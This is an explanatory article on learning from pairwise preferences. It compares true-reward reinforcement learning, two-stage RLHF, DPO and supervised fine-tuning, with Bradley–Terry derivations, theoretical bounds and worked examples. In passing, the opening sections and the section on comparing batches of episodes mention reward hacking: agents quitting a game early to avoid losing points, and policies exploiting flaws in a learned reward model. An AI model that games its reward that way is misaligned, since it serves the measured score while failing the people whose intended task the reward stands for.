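# Learning from preferences alone, compared with true rewards, reward models and supervised fine-tuning

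## Rewards, preferences and the methods being compared

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number that rates the result, and changes its behaviour to get higher numbers. Preference-based learning replaces the number with a comparison. A person or a program looks at two pieces of behaviour and marks the better one, without saying how good either is. Early on, researchers tried this in simulated control tasks and games, and the release of ChatGPT later made the technique widely known.

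A comparison carries less information than a pair of scores. If one attempt scored 12 and another 9, we can tell which was better, but we can't recover the scores from that judgment alone. Researchers accept the weaker signal because good scores are hard to obtain. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) point out in *B-Pref* that a scoring rule gets harder to write as tasks approach the complexity of cooking or driving. Agents can also exploit a flawed rule. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, mention agents that quit a game early to avoid losing points.

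### A robot arm and a drawer

*Meta-World* (2019) is a collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as opening a drawer. At each step, the simulator describes the scene in 39 numbers, called the state. The arm then takes an action, which moves the gripper in three dimensions and applies a torque to its fingers. The policy is the rule that links state to action, here a neural network that takes in the state and gives a probability for every possible action.

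The simulator gives a reward after each action. In Meta-World the reward generally lies between 0 and 10 per step, according to *Neuron-level Balance between Stability and Plasticity in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The return is the sum of the rewards over a stretch of behaviour. If three steps give rewards of 1, 3 and 8, the return is 12. Many algorithms discount later rewards by a factor γ per step. With γ = 0.9, the discounted return here is 1 + 2.7 + 6.48 = 10.18.

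Three further quantities describe what an agent can expect:

- Q(s, a), the action-value function, is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on.
- V(s), the state-value function, is the average of Q(s, a) over the actions the policy might take in s.
- A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) is the advantage, or how much better an action is than the policy's average.

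Suppose the gripper has closed on the drawer handle, and the policy pulls half the time and pushes the other half. If pulling leads to an expected return of 400 and pushing to 200, then V is 300, and the advantages are +100 for pulling and −100 for pushing. An algorithm that makes actions with a positive advantage more likely will teach the arm to pull.

The "true reward" in such experiments is the number that the task assigns, which researchers use to score the final policy. A programmer wrote the function that computes it, and that function can be wrong. *Meta-World+* (2025) reports that the first version of the Meta-World benchmark had one reward function, designed for picking up an object and placing it past a wall. Its creators adapted this function to other tasks by deleting steps. On some of those tasks, maximising the reward never produced a policy with a high success rate. Meta-World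 therefore defines success separately. For example, a drawer counts as open when it is within 0.03 simulator length units of its target.

The usual set-up for language models is simpler. Lambert (2025) describes it in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*: the state is a prompt and the action is the whole answer. Each answer gets a single score and there is no discounting, so reward and return are the same.

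### Pairwise preferences and the Bradley–Terry model

A pairwise preference labels one of two short clips of the arm as better. If the gripper reaches the handle in clip A and waves about beside the cabinet in clip B, the label is "A is better". The label doesn't record how much better A is, so it would be the same if A had ended with the drawer wide open.

Judges are not perfectly consistent, so a learner needs some assumption about how labels relate to quality. Nearly all the methods discussed here borrow it from a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each item has a hidden score R, and the chance that a judge prefers A to B is the logistic function of the difference:

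P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

| Gap in score | Chance that the better item gets the label |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 3 | 95% |

For clips of behaviour, R is the return over the clip, so small differences per step add up. If one 50-step clip earns 0.1 more reward per step than another, its return is 5 higher, and the model gives the right label a probability of 99.3%.

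This formula depends only on the differences between scores. Adding the same constant to every score changes no probability, so preferences cannot determine the absolute level of a reward. They can determine the size of a difference, but only relative to the judge's noise. Lee and colleagues make this explicit by multiplying the returns by a constant β. At β = 0 the judge is equally likely to pick either item, and as β grows without limit the judge always picks the item with the higher return. The model cannot represent a judge who usually prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, because no assignment of scores fits those preferences.

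### Four ways to train a policy

**Reinforcement learning on the true reward.** The policy acts in the environment, a program computes the reward at each step, and the algorithm estimates which actions did better than average and makes them more likely. The cycle then repeats. Two algorithms recur in the experiments: proximal policy optimization (PPO), which learns only from recent behaviour, and soft actor-critic (SAC), which also reuses stored experience. This method needs no labels or examples, but it requires a reward that a program can calculate and an environment where many failures are acceptable.

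**Two-stage RLHF** (reinforcement learning from human feedback) starts with a judge, not always human, who compares pairs of behaviours. A network called the reward model learns to score behaviours in a way that fits these comparisons. Its training loss for one pair is −log σ(r(better) − r(worse)), where r is the score and σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula, so the loss falls as the preferred behaviour's score rises relative to the other's. The policy then trains by reinforcement learning on the reward model's scores. In robotics the two stages usually alternate, with new behaviour supplying new pairs to compare.

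Language models start from a network that can already write, and training adds a penalty for leaving it behind. The policy maximises

average reward-model score − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

The reference model is a frozen copy of the starting network. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of the policy's probability for each answer divided by the reference model's. The β here sets the strength of the penalty and is unrelated to the judge's β above. An answer whose probability has doubled contributes log 2, about 0.69, so at β = 0.1 the penalty lowers its reward by about 0.07 points. A reward model only approximates the judge, so without the penalty the policy can drift towards odd answers that score highly but that no judge would like. Control agents usually start from random weights, so they have no starting behaviour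 worth preserving.

Two-stage RLHF needs comparisons, plus prompts or an environment in which the policy can produce new behaviour. Lambert reports that InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose recipe ChatGPT followed, used roughly 10,000 examples for the initial fine-tuning, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Kaufmann and colleagues note that engineers can test the separate reward model on its own and use it to score behaviour that nobody has labelled. However, they add that the model learns to predict comparisons and then is used for a different purpose, which may lead to a worse policy.

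**Direct preference methods** train the policy without a reward model, making the better item of each pair more probable relative to the worse one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is the standard version for language models. It scores an answer by the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model. This score is called the implicit reward. In its basic form, DPO needs only a fixed set of pairs and the frozen reference model, and the policy does not have to generate anything during training.

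*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) calls these methods "reward-free" and two-stage RLHF "reward-based", and *RoDiF* (2026) applies the same division to robotics. Direct learning from preferences predates DPO, but Kaufmann and colleagues report that few people used it for a long time before work on language models revived it.

**Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** trains the policy to imitate examples by raising the probability of each next word or movement they contain. Roboticists call this behaviour cloning. SFT needs demonstrations of good behaviour but no comparisons or rewards, and the quality of the demonstrations limits the result. Someone who can recognise a well-opened drawer may still be unable to steer a robot arm to open one. Plain imitation also includes no examples of what to avoid, whereas every comparison contains a rejected item. When only pairs are available,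 researchers can still run SFT on the preferred item from each.

### What "preference-only" can mean

People often describe direct methods as learning from preferences alone. This can mean that nobody trained a reward model, or that the policy's loss uses only which item won and no scores. In the strictest sense, it means that no numerical reward was used anywhere, even to make the labels. A method can fit one of these meanings but not another.

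| Set-up | No reward model trained | No score in the policy's loss | No numerical reward anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on pairs that people compared | yes | yes | yes |
| Direct method on pairs labelled from the true reward | yes | yes | no |
| DPO on pairs ranked by a reward model | no | yes | no |
| DPO with margins taken from numerical ratings | yes | no | no |
| Two-stage RLHF on pairs that people compared | no | no | no |

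The margins in the fourth row belong to a variant of DPO that requires the preferred answer to lead by some minimum amount. If that amount is based on the difference between a rater's scores for the two answers, the loss uses numerical scores even though there is no reward model. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) adds another mixed case, reward distillation, which uses a reward model but no reinforcement learning. Since a method can drop either reinforcement learning or the reward model without dropping the other, an experiment that drops both at once cannot show which change mattered.

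### Where the labels come from

Human judges are the original source and the most expensive one. They make mistakes, and they also notice things that a scoring rule misses.

Most experiments in simulated control instead use a scripted teacher, a program that adds up the true reward over each clip and marks the clip with the larger sum as better. It labels clips instantly and for free, and because the true reward is known, researchers can measure exactly how well the trained agent does. But its labels are unrealistically clean, so Lee and colleagues built versions with human-like faults. One draws its labels from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, another gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, and a short-sighted one weights each step at 0.9 of the step after it, so the end of a clip counts most. Others label the pair a tie when the returns are close, or skip the question when neither clip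 contains anything worthwhile.

Even so, a scripted teacher may be a poor substitute for a person. In a maze task in *Preference Transformer* (2023), the human judge considered which way the agent was heading, but the script did not. In *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023), one of the methods tested did much worse with scripted labels than with human ones, and the paper warns against treating the two as interchangeable.

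For language models, the judge is now often another model. Lambert writes that most popular datasets for direct methods consist of pairs in which a strong model picked the better answer. The known biases of such judges include favouring long answers and text that resembles their own. A reward model trained earlier can also pick the preferred answer, as can an answer checker, which compares solutions to a maths problem with the known result and pairs a correct one with an incorrect one. The checker's output amounts to a true reward of 1 or 0, so it is similar to the scripted teacher. Some developers don't have each pair judged. For Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two openly released language models, the preferred answers came from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a model of the same family with 0.6 billion.

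### Two questions

Comparing a policy trained on preferences with one trained on the true reward requires tasks where the true reward is known, so most of the evidence comes from simulation and scripted teachers. Lee and colleagues divide the average return of the preference-trained agent by that of an agent trained on the true reward. For robot manipulation, they use success rate instead of return. A ratio of 1 means that the two agents performed equally well on the chosen measure. The ratio can exceed 1 because the reward-trained agent doesn't always achieve the best possible score. Its training may have gone badly or, where success is the measure, its reward may have been a poor guide to the task.

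Whether a direct preference method beats SFT and two-stage RLHF on the same data depends on how success is measured and what counts as the same data. Most uses of a language model have no true reward, so researchers count wins before a human or machine judge, or correct answers on a test. Methods given the same labels can still train on different text. Given 10,000 labelled pairs, a direct method trains on all 20,000 answers, while SFT on the winners uses half of them. Two-stage RLHF starts from the same 10,000 labels, but its policy then writes new answers for the reward model to score, so it trains on text that no judge has compared. If two-stage RLHF does better, the reason may be the reward model or the new answers.

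## How much a comparison tells a learner

A comparison can leave out both the zero point and the scale of the reward. The zero point seldom matters, because adding 100 to every return doesn't change which policy is best. It does matter when episodes vary in length and the constant is added at every step, because an agent can then collect more reward by prolonging an episode. Most of the theory avoids this problem by fixing the number of steps, H.

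The scale matters when a policy's results depend on chance. Suppose policy A always returns 1, while policy B returns 0 with probability 0.6 and 10 with probability 0.4. Reinforcement learning usually ranks policies by expected return, which is 4 for B, so B ranks higher. But a judge who watches one episode of each and always picks the higher return will prefer A 60% of the time.

Collecting more of these labels doesn't help. If B's good outcome were worth 1.2 instead of 10, the judge would give the same labels, but B's mean would be only 0.48 and A would be the better policy. B is better if its good outcome is worth more than 2.5, and labels from a noiseless judge don't show whether it is.

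Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) use a similar example in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* to prove that this limit holds for any learner. The judge always prefers the first of three end states to the second, and the second to the third. One action always leads to the second state, and the other leads to the first or third with equal chances. Scores of 0.5, 0 and −1 fit the labels and give the first action the higher average score. Scores of 1, 0 and −0.5 fit them equally well but give the second action the higher average. If each action had only one possible outcome, the order alone would be enough to find the best action.

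### What the noise adds

A Bradley–Terry judge picks A 73.1% of the time when B returns 0, but only 0.012% of the time when B returns 10. Overall, A wins 0.6 × 73.1% + 0.4 × 0.012% = 43.9% of comparisons, so B now wins the majority.

That reversal depends on how noisy the judge is. If we double the judge's consistency (β = 2 in the notation of Lee and colleagues), A wins 52.8% of comparisons and is ahead again. The lead changes at about β = 1.6. The overall win rate therefore doesn't reliably show which policy has the higher mean.

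A learner can do better by comparing A with each of B's two outcomes separately. If the judge prefers one item to another with probability p, the Bradley–Terry model implies that the first is worth ln(p / (1 − p)) more. A's 73.1% win rate over the poor outcome means that A is worth 1 more, and its 0.012% win rate over the good outcome means that A is worth 9 less. Weighting these differences by how often each outcome occurs gives 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 9 = −3, which is A's mean minus B's. If the learner doesn't know β, every difference is multiplied by the same factor, and B still comes out ahead.

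Measuring a large gap between two items from comparisons takes many labels, because the worse item almost never wins. Where the logistic function is nearly flat, a big change in the gap hardly alters the win rate. The theory accounts for this with a constant κ, which is 1 divided by the function's slope.

| Gap in return | Chance that the worse item wins | κ | Labels needed to measure the gap with a standard error of 0.5 |
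|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 5.1 | about 20 |
| 3 | 4.7% | 22 | about 90 |
| 5 | 0.67% | 150 | about 600 |
| 9 | 0.012% | 8,105 | about 32,000 |

Choosing the better policy can take far fewer labels than measuring the gap. Suppose the judge compares A with each of B's outcomes 100 times, and the good outcome wins every time. We can then be 95% confident that the good outcome loses less than 3% of the time, which puts it at least 3.5 above A. It only has to be 1.5 above A for B to be the better policy. Measuring the gap also takes fewer labels when there are intermediate outcomes. If some episodes returned 2, 3 and so on up to 9, a learner could measure nine gaps of 1 and add them up instead of measuring one gap of 9.

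### Turning comparisons into rewards

Wang and colleagues use this idea to connect a judge to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. The algorithm asks for rewards as usual, and an interface supplies approximate ones. It works as follows:

1. Run a random policy once and keep the resulting trajectory, τ₀, as a fixed reference.
2. Start with a set of candidate reward functions.
3. When the algorithm asks for the reward of a trajectory τ, check whether the candidates roughly agree on how much better τ is than τ₀. If they do, return that difference without asking the judge.
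4. If they disagree, ask the judge to compare τ with τ₀ m times. Convert the win rate into a gap, return the gap as the reward, and discard the candidates that fit the accumulated answers badly.

Every reward is measured relative to τ₀, so the zero point is arbitrary. If the reference were an episode of A, then given enough labels, B's poor outcome would get a reward near −1 and its good outcome a reward near 9.

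The rewards contain errors, so the algorithm must tolerate them. Wang and colleagues call an algorithm g(ε)-robust if it still finds a policy within ε of the best when every reward is off by up to g(ε). In environments small enough for the learner to keep a table of all states and actions, any algorithm with a guarantee can tolerate an error of ε/(4H) per step, where H is the number of steps in an episode, if it is run to twice the precision. For 50-step episodes and ε = 1, the tolerated error is 0.005 per step.

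The main theorem covers two kinds of cost. The number of episodes is the same as the algorithm would need with true rewards. The number of questions to the judge is at most

Õ(κ² · d² / g(ε)²)

where Õ hides constants and logarithms, and κ takes its largest value over the possible gaps. The eluder dimension, d, measures how many mistakes a learner can make, in the worst case, before it has pinned down the reward function. This count depends on how hard the reward is to learn and how precise it must be, so the judge doesn't have to label every episode.

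The labels can still outnumber the episodes. In a small environment with |S| states and |A| actions, where the judge compares single steps, one of the paper's algorithms needs about H³|S||A|/ε² episodes and κ²H²|S|²|A|²/ε² labels. With 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and rewards between 0 and 1, this is roughly 100 labels per episode, ignoring the hidden factors. If the judge compares whole episodes with returns between 0 and 10, κ can reach about 22,000, and the bound contains κ². Wang and colleagues' claim of "small or no extra costs" is therefore safest when applied to interaction with the environment.

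They also show that a specialised algorithm can use fewer labels. It fits the reward directly to the comparisons, which reduces the dependence on d from cubic to linear in one class of problems, but the number of labels then also depends on how hard the environment's dynamics are to learn.

The proof relies on strong assumptions. The true reward must be among the candidates, which rules out mis-specification. The judge's answers must follow a known function of the gap, and its slope must stay above some positive number.

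Knowing the function matters even when the learner has the exact win rates. In another of the paper's examples, the first state beats the second 70% of the time, the second beats the third 80% of the time, and the first beats the third 90.3% of the time. The logistic function turns these rates into scores of 0.847, 0 and −1.386. A different function fits them equally well with scores of 0.2, 0 and −0.3. Now compare the second state with a gamble that leads to the first state 61% of the time and to the third 39% of the time. The gamble is slightly worse under the logistic scores and slightly better under the other scores. The published proof swaps the two chances, which makes the gamble worse under both sets of scores. The two sets rank the gamble differently only when the chance of the first state is between 60% and 62%, so in this case a modest error in the function would rarely change the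 decision.

The proof also treats m answers to the same question as independent draws. This is less realistic for a person than for a program, because someone who has just chosen between two clips will probably choose the same one again. Wang and colleagues raise a similar doubt about their extension to longer rankings, because they think one person is unlikely to judge several copies of the same pair independently.

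### Preferences that go in circles

A judge's preferences can form a cycle. For example, the judge might prefer behaviour X to Y 90% of the time, Y to Z 60% of the time, and Z to X 60% of the time. Whichever behaviour a policy picks, the judge prefers another one more often than not, so no policy is best in the ordinary sense.

Wang and colleagues use the von Neumann winner, a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy. One always exists if policies may choose at random. Here it plays X and Y one-sixth of the time each and Z two-thirds of the time, which gives it a win rate of exactly 50% against each of the three behaviours. Z gets the most weight because it never loses by much, whereas Y loses heavily to X.

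To find this policy, the method runs two learners in separate copies of the environment. After each episode, the judge compares the two final states. The preferred learner receives a reward of 1 and the other receives 0, so each trains against an opponent that keeps improving. In a small environment, Õ(|S|²|A|H³/ε²) episodes are enough to find a policy within ε of a von Neumann winner, with one label per pair of episodes. For environments with infinitely many states but linear structure, the number of episodes grows as d⁷H¹⁴/ε⁷, where d is the number of features. This bound proves that learning is possible, but it is far too large to guide an experiment. When the judge's preference depends on the whole trajectory, Wang and colleagues use a different algorithm that also learns the environment's dynamics.

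These bounds don't contain κ, because the learner optimises win rates and never has to convert them into rewards. But ε measures a shortfall in win rate rather than in return, and the policy that wins most often may not have the highest mean return. With the noiseless judge, the von Neumann winner between A and B is A, although B returns four times as much on average. Wang and colleagues note that the two standards agree if the judge follows a reward-based model and the environment has no randomness. This example fails the second condition because B's outcomes are random.

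### Learning from one label per round

A learner may have to perform well while it is still learning, and regret measures how much return it loses during that time. In each of T rounds, the learner runs two policies and receives one label. The regret for that round is the expected return of the best policy minus the average expected return of the two it ran. If total regret grows more slowly than T, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

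Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2023), in *Dueling RL*, assume that a trajectory's score is a weighted sum of d known features with unknown weights. A feature can describe the whole trajectory, such as whether the arm ever touched the cabinet, so the score need not split into rewards for each step. Their algorithm keeps every policy that the labels haven't ruled out. It then runs the two whose features differ in the direction it knows least about. If the learner already knows how the environment responds to actions, the leading terms of the bound are

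regret ≤ Õ((κ + BW) · d · √T)

where B limits the size of the features and W the size of the weights. Because of the √T, four times as many rounds halve the average loss. The growth with d and T is close to the best possible, since even learners that see numerical rewards cannot beat d√T in the simplest version of this problem. The abstract leaves κ out of the bound, but the theorems include it. It grows exponentially with BW, and B can itself grow with the length of the episode.

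When the learner must also discover the dynamics, the bound becomes

regret ≤ Õ(κd√T + H²√(|S||A|dT) + H^1.5 · |S| · √(|A|dT))

The extra terms come from having to learn where each action leads. The algorithm is also hard to run, because it has to search a huge class of policies that may depend on everything that has happened in the episode.

Pacchiano and colleagues also argue that the policy with the best expected score wins most often. This follows from their definition of a comparison between policies, which applies the logistic function to the difference in expected scores. By that definition, A would beat B only 4.7% of the time, but a Bradley–Terry judge who compares one episode from each picks A 43.9% of the time. This problem does not affect the regret bound, because its labels come from sampled episodes.

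Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao (2026), in *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback*, replace the linear score with a much broader family of smooth functions. They describe these functions with a kernel, a formula for how similar two combinations of state and action are. Their algorithm, PROSTO, fits a reward function to the labels and adds random noise to it so that the two policies try unfamiliar behaviour. It then plans with the result. Its running time grows only polynomially with the number of rounds, K. For large K, the leading term is

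regret ≤ Õ(κ · H^2.5 · K^(1 − (b − 1)² / (2b(b + 1))))

Here b = 1 + 2ν/n, where ν measures how smooth the functions are and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state and an action. At b = 3 the exponent is 5/6, so halving the average loss takes 64 times as many rounds. At b = 2, it takes 4,096 times as many. The drawer task uses 39 numbers for the state and 4 for the action, so n = 43. With ν = 2.5, a common choice, the exponent is 0.997, and the guarantee gives almost no information about a training run of any realistic length.

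The constant κ is also large here, because it covers every possible difference in return between −H and H. It is about 22,000 for 10-step episodes and about 5 × 10²¹ for 50-step episodes. A learner's actual regret may be much lower than the upper bound. Pavlovic and colleagues leave open whether their bound has the best possible growth rate. They suspect that improving it would need a different technique, because the known method for numerical rewards divides the environment into regions, and a learner can't tell in advance which regions a whole trajectory will visit.

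### Comparing batches of episodes

The interface of Wang and colleagues and PROSTO both estimate rewards as an intermediate step. Zhang, Wei and Ying (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, try to avoid this step because a fitted reward model can overfit its labels and misjudge behaviour unlike any in its data. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Learning From Trajectory Preference Feedback*, point out that a policy can exploit a reward model's flaws, and give this as a related reason to learn directly from comparisons.

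Zhang and colleagues assume a noiseless judge, the case where single comparisons fail. They solve this by having the judge compare two batches of M episodes and pick the one with the higher average return. In the example, a batch of A episodes always averages 1, and a batch of two B episodes averages more than 1 if either returns 10. B therefore wins 64% of comparisons with batches of two and 92% with batches of five. In general, the batch size M has to be on the order of D²/Δ², where D is the largest possible return and Δ is the smallest gap in expected return between the best action and any other.

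This doesn't contradict the impossibility result for noiseless judges, because the judge must now consider how much better one episode is than another, even though the label still contains only one bit. To decide which batch has the higher average, the judge must weigh one very good episode against several slightly worse ones.

The algorithm, BSAD, works backwards from the last step of an episode. In each state it makes pairs of actions compete until one action is reliably ahead of all the others. It then moves to the step before and repeats the process, following the actions it has already chosen for the rest of the episode. With a suitable batch size, the number of episodes it needs to find the best policy is at most

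Õ(|S| · |A|³ · H³ · D² · log(1/δ) / (Δ² · p²))

where δ is the allowed chance of failure and p is the probability of reaching the hardest state to reach, under the policy that reaches it most often. The bound becomes large when two actions are nearly equal or some state is hard to reach. Bounds for learning from true rewards suffer from the same problems, but one that Zhang and colleagues list for comparison grows with |A| rather than |A|³.

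They tested BSAD in a two-step environment where the better action returned 10 one time in ten and slightly less than 1 otherwise, while the other action always returned 1. The labels came from comparing average true rewards. With batches of two or four, BSAD settled on the wrong policy. We should expect this, because a batch of four contains a 10 only 34% of the time. With larger batches, it found the best policy and learned about as fast as Q-learning, a standard algorithm trained on the true rewards. This small test shows that the method works as designed. Later work applies policy-gradient methods to larger problems without a reward model.

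### The case for asking how much better

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) argues that developers of language models should collect cardinal feedback, meaning labels that record how much better one answer is. In the paper's example, one model fixes a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100, while another has slightly better style on two prompts, worth 0.2 each. The second model wins on two of the three prompts, but the first is far more valuable.

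Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm that receives only the order of answers can always choose the most preferred model. Different prompts play the role here that chance plays in the example of A and B. The order of answers would be enough if a model could give the best answer to every prompt, but training can improve some answers while making others worse. In one DPO run, they found that the loss rose on 27% of the validation prompts even though the average loss fell.

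The two-policy example supports their theorem when the judge is noiseless, because the labels are the same whether B's good outcome is worth 1.2 or 10. Wang and colleagues get a positive result by assuming a judge whose errors reveal the size of the gap. The disagreement is therefore over whether real judges make such errors.

Whitfill and Slocum doubt that how often people prefer one answer shows how much better it is. People will almost always prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice, so the Bradley–Terry model would treat the two improvements as equally large. The same problem affects the choice between A and B if the labels come from the scripted teacher that gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, whatever the gap. A beats B's poor outcome in 90% of comparisons and loses to its good outcome in 90%. A learner that uses the logistic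 formula infers a gap of 2.2 in both cases. It calculates that A is better by 0.6 × 2.2 − 0.4 × 2.2 = 0.44 and chooses the wrong policy, and more labels would only increase its confidence in that choice.

They also object that real datasets usually contain one comparison per pair of answers, so nobody can observe how often the judge would choose each. This is less serious than it sounds, because a reward model pools information across similar pairs, as the algorithm in *Dueling RL* does through its features. But pooling still requires the judge's errors to have the right form.

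Whitfill and Slocum collected cardinal labels by asking five people how much they would pay to replace the worse answer in each pair with the better one. The dataset covers more than 25,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models, and a collection released by Anthropic. The labellers reported that naming an amount added about 6–10% to the time per pair. The payments were hypothetical, and the researchers rescaled each person's answers to make them comparable.

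They offer two pieces of evidence that these amounts contain information that ordinary labels miss. The first is that the amounts cluster more tightly around the centre than a logistic distribution would, with fewer large values. This is indirect evidence at best, because the Bradley–Terry model describes the judge's noise on a given pair and doesn't specify how gaps vary from one pair to another. For the second, they trained one model on the amounts and another on the order alone, then compared each model's implicit rewards with amounts neither had seen. The squared error was 56% lower for the model trained on amounts. That shows the amounts are more than random noise, although this model had the advantage of training on the same kind of number the test measured.

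Cardinal labels would settle the two-policy example quickly. A person who would pay $1 to go from B's poor outcome to A's, and $9 to go from A's to B's good one, has given both gaps in two answers. If the answers are noisy, averaging reduces the error at the same rate for large gaps as for small ones, so the number of labels needed doesn't grow exponentially with κ, as the number of comparisons does. Whitfill and Slocum prove that, with enough data, training on such amounts selects the most preferred model. The proof assumes that $5 is worth exactly five times as much as $1 to the person answering, and that the amounts people state match how much they value the improvements. If people overstate the value of small improvements and understate that of large ones, the learner could still choose A.

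## Training a language model directly on preference pairs

Direct preference optimization (DPO) assumes that judges' errors follow the Bradley–Terry model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed that under this assumption a developer can skip the reward model and still aim for the same policy as two-stage RLHF. They solved the RLHF objective analytically and turned the solution into a loss on preference pairs.

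### From a penalised reward to a loss on pairs

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. The reference model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their rewards are 1, 2 and 0. With a penalty weight β of 1, two-stage RLHF trains a policy π to maximize average reward minus β × KL(π ‖ reference). The reference model scores 1.1, which is its average reward with no penalty. Always answering B gives a reward of 2 but a penalty of ln(1/0.3) = 1.20, so it scores 0.80. The best policy is between these two.

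We can find it exactly. Multiply each reference probability by an exponential of the reward:

π_best(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The partition function, Z, is the sum of these products over all answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β log(π_best(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z

If we put this expression for the reward into the objective, the objective becomes β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π_best). The first term is the same for every policy. The second is zero when π equals π_best and negative otherwise, so π_best is the only optimum.

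| Answer | Reference | Reward | Reference × exp(reward) | Optimal policy | log(optimal / reference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 1.359 | 0.360 | −0.329 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | 2.217 | 0.587 | 0.671 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.053 | −1.329 |

Here Z is 3.776, and the optimal policy scores ln Z = 1.329. The penalty weight β determines how far the policy moves from the reference. At β = 0.1 the policy would answer B more than 99.9% of the time, while at β = 10 the probabilities would be 0.494, 0.327 and 0.179, close to the reference.

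Rafailov and colleagues took this formula from earlier work. The formula is hard to use directly on a language model because Z is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word pieces that a model writes one at a time), there are more than 10^469 possible answers of 100 tokens.

Two answers to a prompt can be compared without Z, because the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards, and the term β log Z is the same for both and cancels. In the example, B's log-ratio minus A's is 0.671 + 0.329 = 1, which is the difference between their rewards. The log-ratios of B and C differ by 2, as do their rewards.

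The last step is to replace π_best with the policy in training and choose the policy that makes the observed labels most probable. For one pair, the loss is

−log σ( β log(π(better) / π_ref(better)) − β log(π(worse) / π_ref(worse)) )

This is the reward model's loss from two-stage RLHF, with the implicit reward β log(π/π_ref) in place of the reward model's score.

### What unlimited comparisons determine

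A Bradley–Terry judge prefers B to A 73.1% of the time, A to C 73.1% of the time, and B to C 88.1% of the time. The average loss on a pair is lowest when the policy's implicit rewards predict the judge's win rate. B's implicit reward must therefore exceed A's by ln(0.731/0.269) = 1, so π(B)/π(A) must be 0.3/0.5 × e = 1.63. By the same calculation, π(A)/π(C) must be 0.5/0.2 × e = 6.80. The only probabilities that have these ratios and add up to 1 are 0.360 for A, 0.587 for B and 0.053 for C. With unlimited labels, DPO reaches the optimal policy without anyone computing Z or supplying the rewards.

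Rafailov and colleagues prove that this works in general. Reward functions that differ only by a constant for each prompt have the same optimal policy, and each family of such functions contains exactly one member of the form β log(π/π_ref). In the example, that member assigns the three answers rewards of −0.329, 0.671 and −1.329. The proof requires the reference model to give every answer a nonzero probability. It also assumes the policy can be any distribution, which a real network with limited capacity and data can only approximate.

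If the judge were twice as consistent, the win rates would rise to 88.1%, 88.1% and 98.2%, and DPO would infer gaps twice as large. The policy would then move as far from the reference as if the developer had halved β.

### What one update does

Computing the loss on a pair requires the log-probability of each answer under both the policy and the reference model. Suppose training has raised the preferred answer's log-probability from −45 to −40 and lowered the rejected one's from −50 to −60. At β = 0.1, Rafailov and colleagues' usual setting, the implicit rewards are 0.5 and −1. The gap is 1.5 and the loss is 0.20, down from 0.69 at the start.

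Each update changes the network's parameters in the direction

β × σ(r̂(worse) − r̂(better)) × (∇ log π(better) − ∇ log π(worse))

where r̂ is the implicit reward and ∇ marks the direction in which a quantity rises fastest. The bracket pushes the preferred answer's log-probability up and the rejected answer's down. The factor in front of it makes the push stronger when the implicit rewards rank the pair wrongly.

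| Lead of the preferred answer in implicit reward | Weight on the pair |
|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 |
| 0 (start of training) | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.05 |

The paper's main text gives this weight correctly, but an appendix reverses the sign, which would favour pairs that the policy already ranks in the right order.

The weight matters because a log-probability has no lower limit. Without the weight, a method could keep improving its objective forever by lowering the log-probability of the rejected answer. Rafailov and colleagues found that leaving out the weight can make a language model degenerate.

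At β = 0.1, a lead of 1 in implicit reward requires the odds between the two answers to change by a factor of e^10, about 22,000. Because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, making each token of a 200-token answer about 5% more likely is enough.

### Where the equivalence with two-stage RLHF fails

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that DPO's derivation hides an assumption. They say that the two methods share an objective only if the optimal policy itself gives the preferred answer the higher probability. That requires, for every pair,

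log(π_ref(better) / π_ref(worse)) > −(r(better) − r(worse)) / β

This condition can fail when the reference model is poor. Suppose the reference model gives the rejected answer a probability of 0.9 and the preferred one 0.1, the reward gap is 1, and β is 1. The preferred answer's weight is 0.1 × e ≈ 0.272 and the rejected answer's is 0.9, so the optimal policy still chooses the rejected answer 77% of the time and the preferred one 23%. The preferred answer would become the more likely one only if the gap exceeded 2.2.

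DPO and two-stage RLHF share this limitation. With labels from a Bradley–Terry judge, the preferred answer wins 73.1% of comparisons, and DPO's loss is lowest when the implicit reward gap is 1. The log-odds of the preferred answer then rise from −2.2 to −1.2, which gives the same probabilities of 23% for the preferred answer and 77% for the rejected one. Yang and colleagues accept in their appendices that the substitution behind DPO holds whichever answer the optimal policy prefers, and that RLHF also ends up favouring the rejected answer here.

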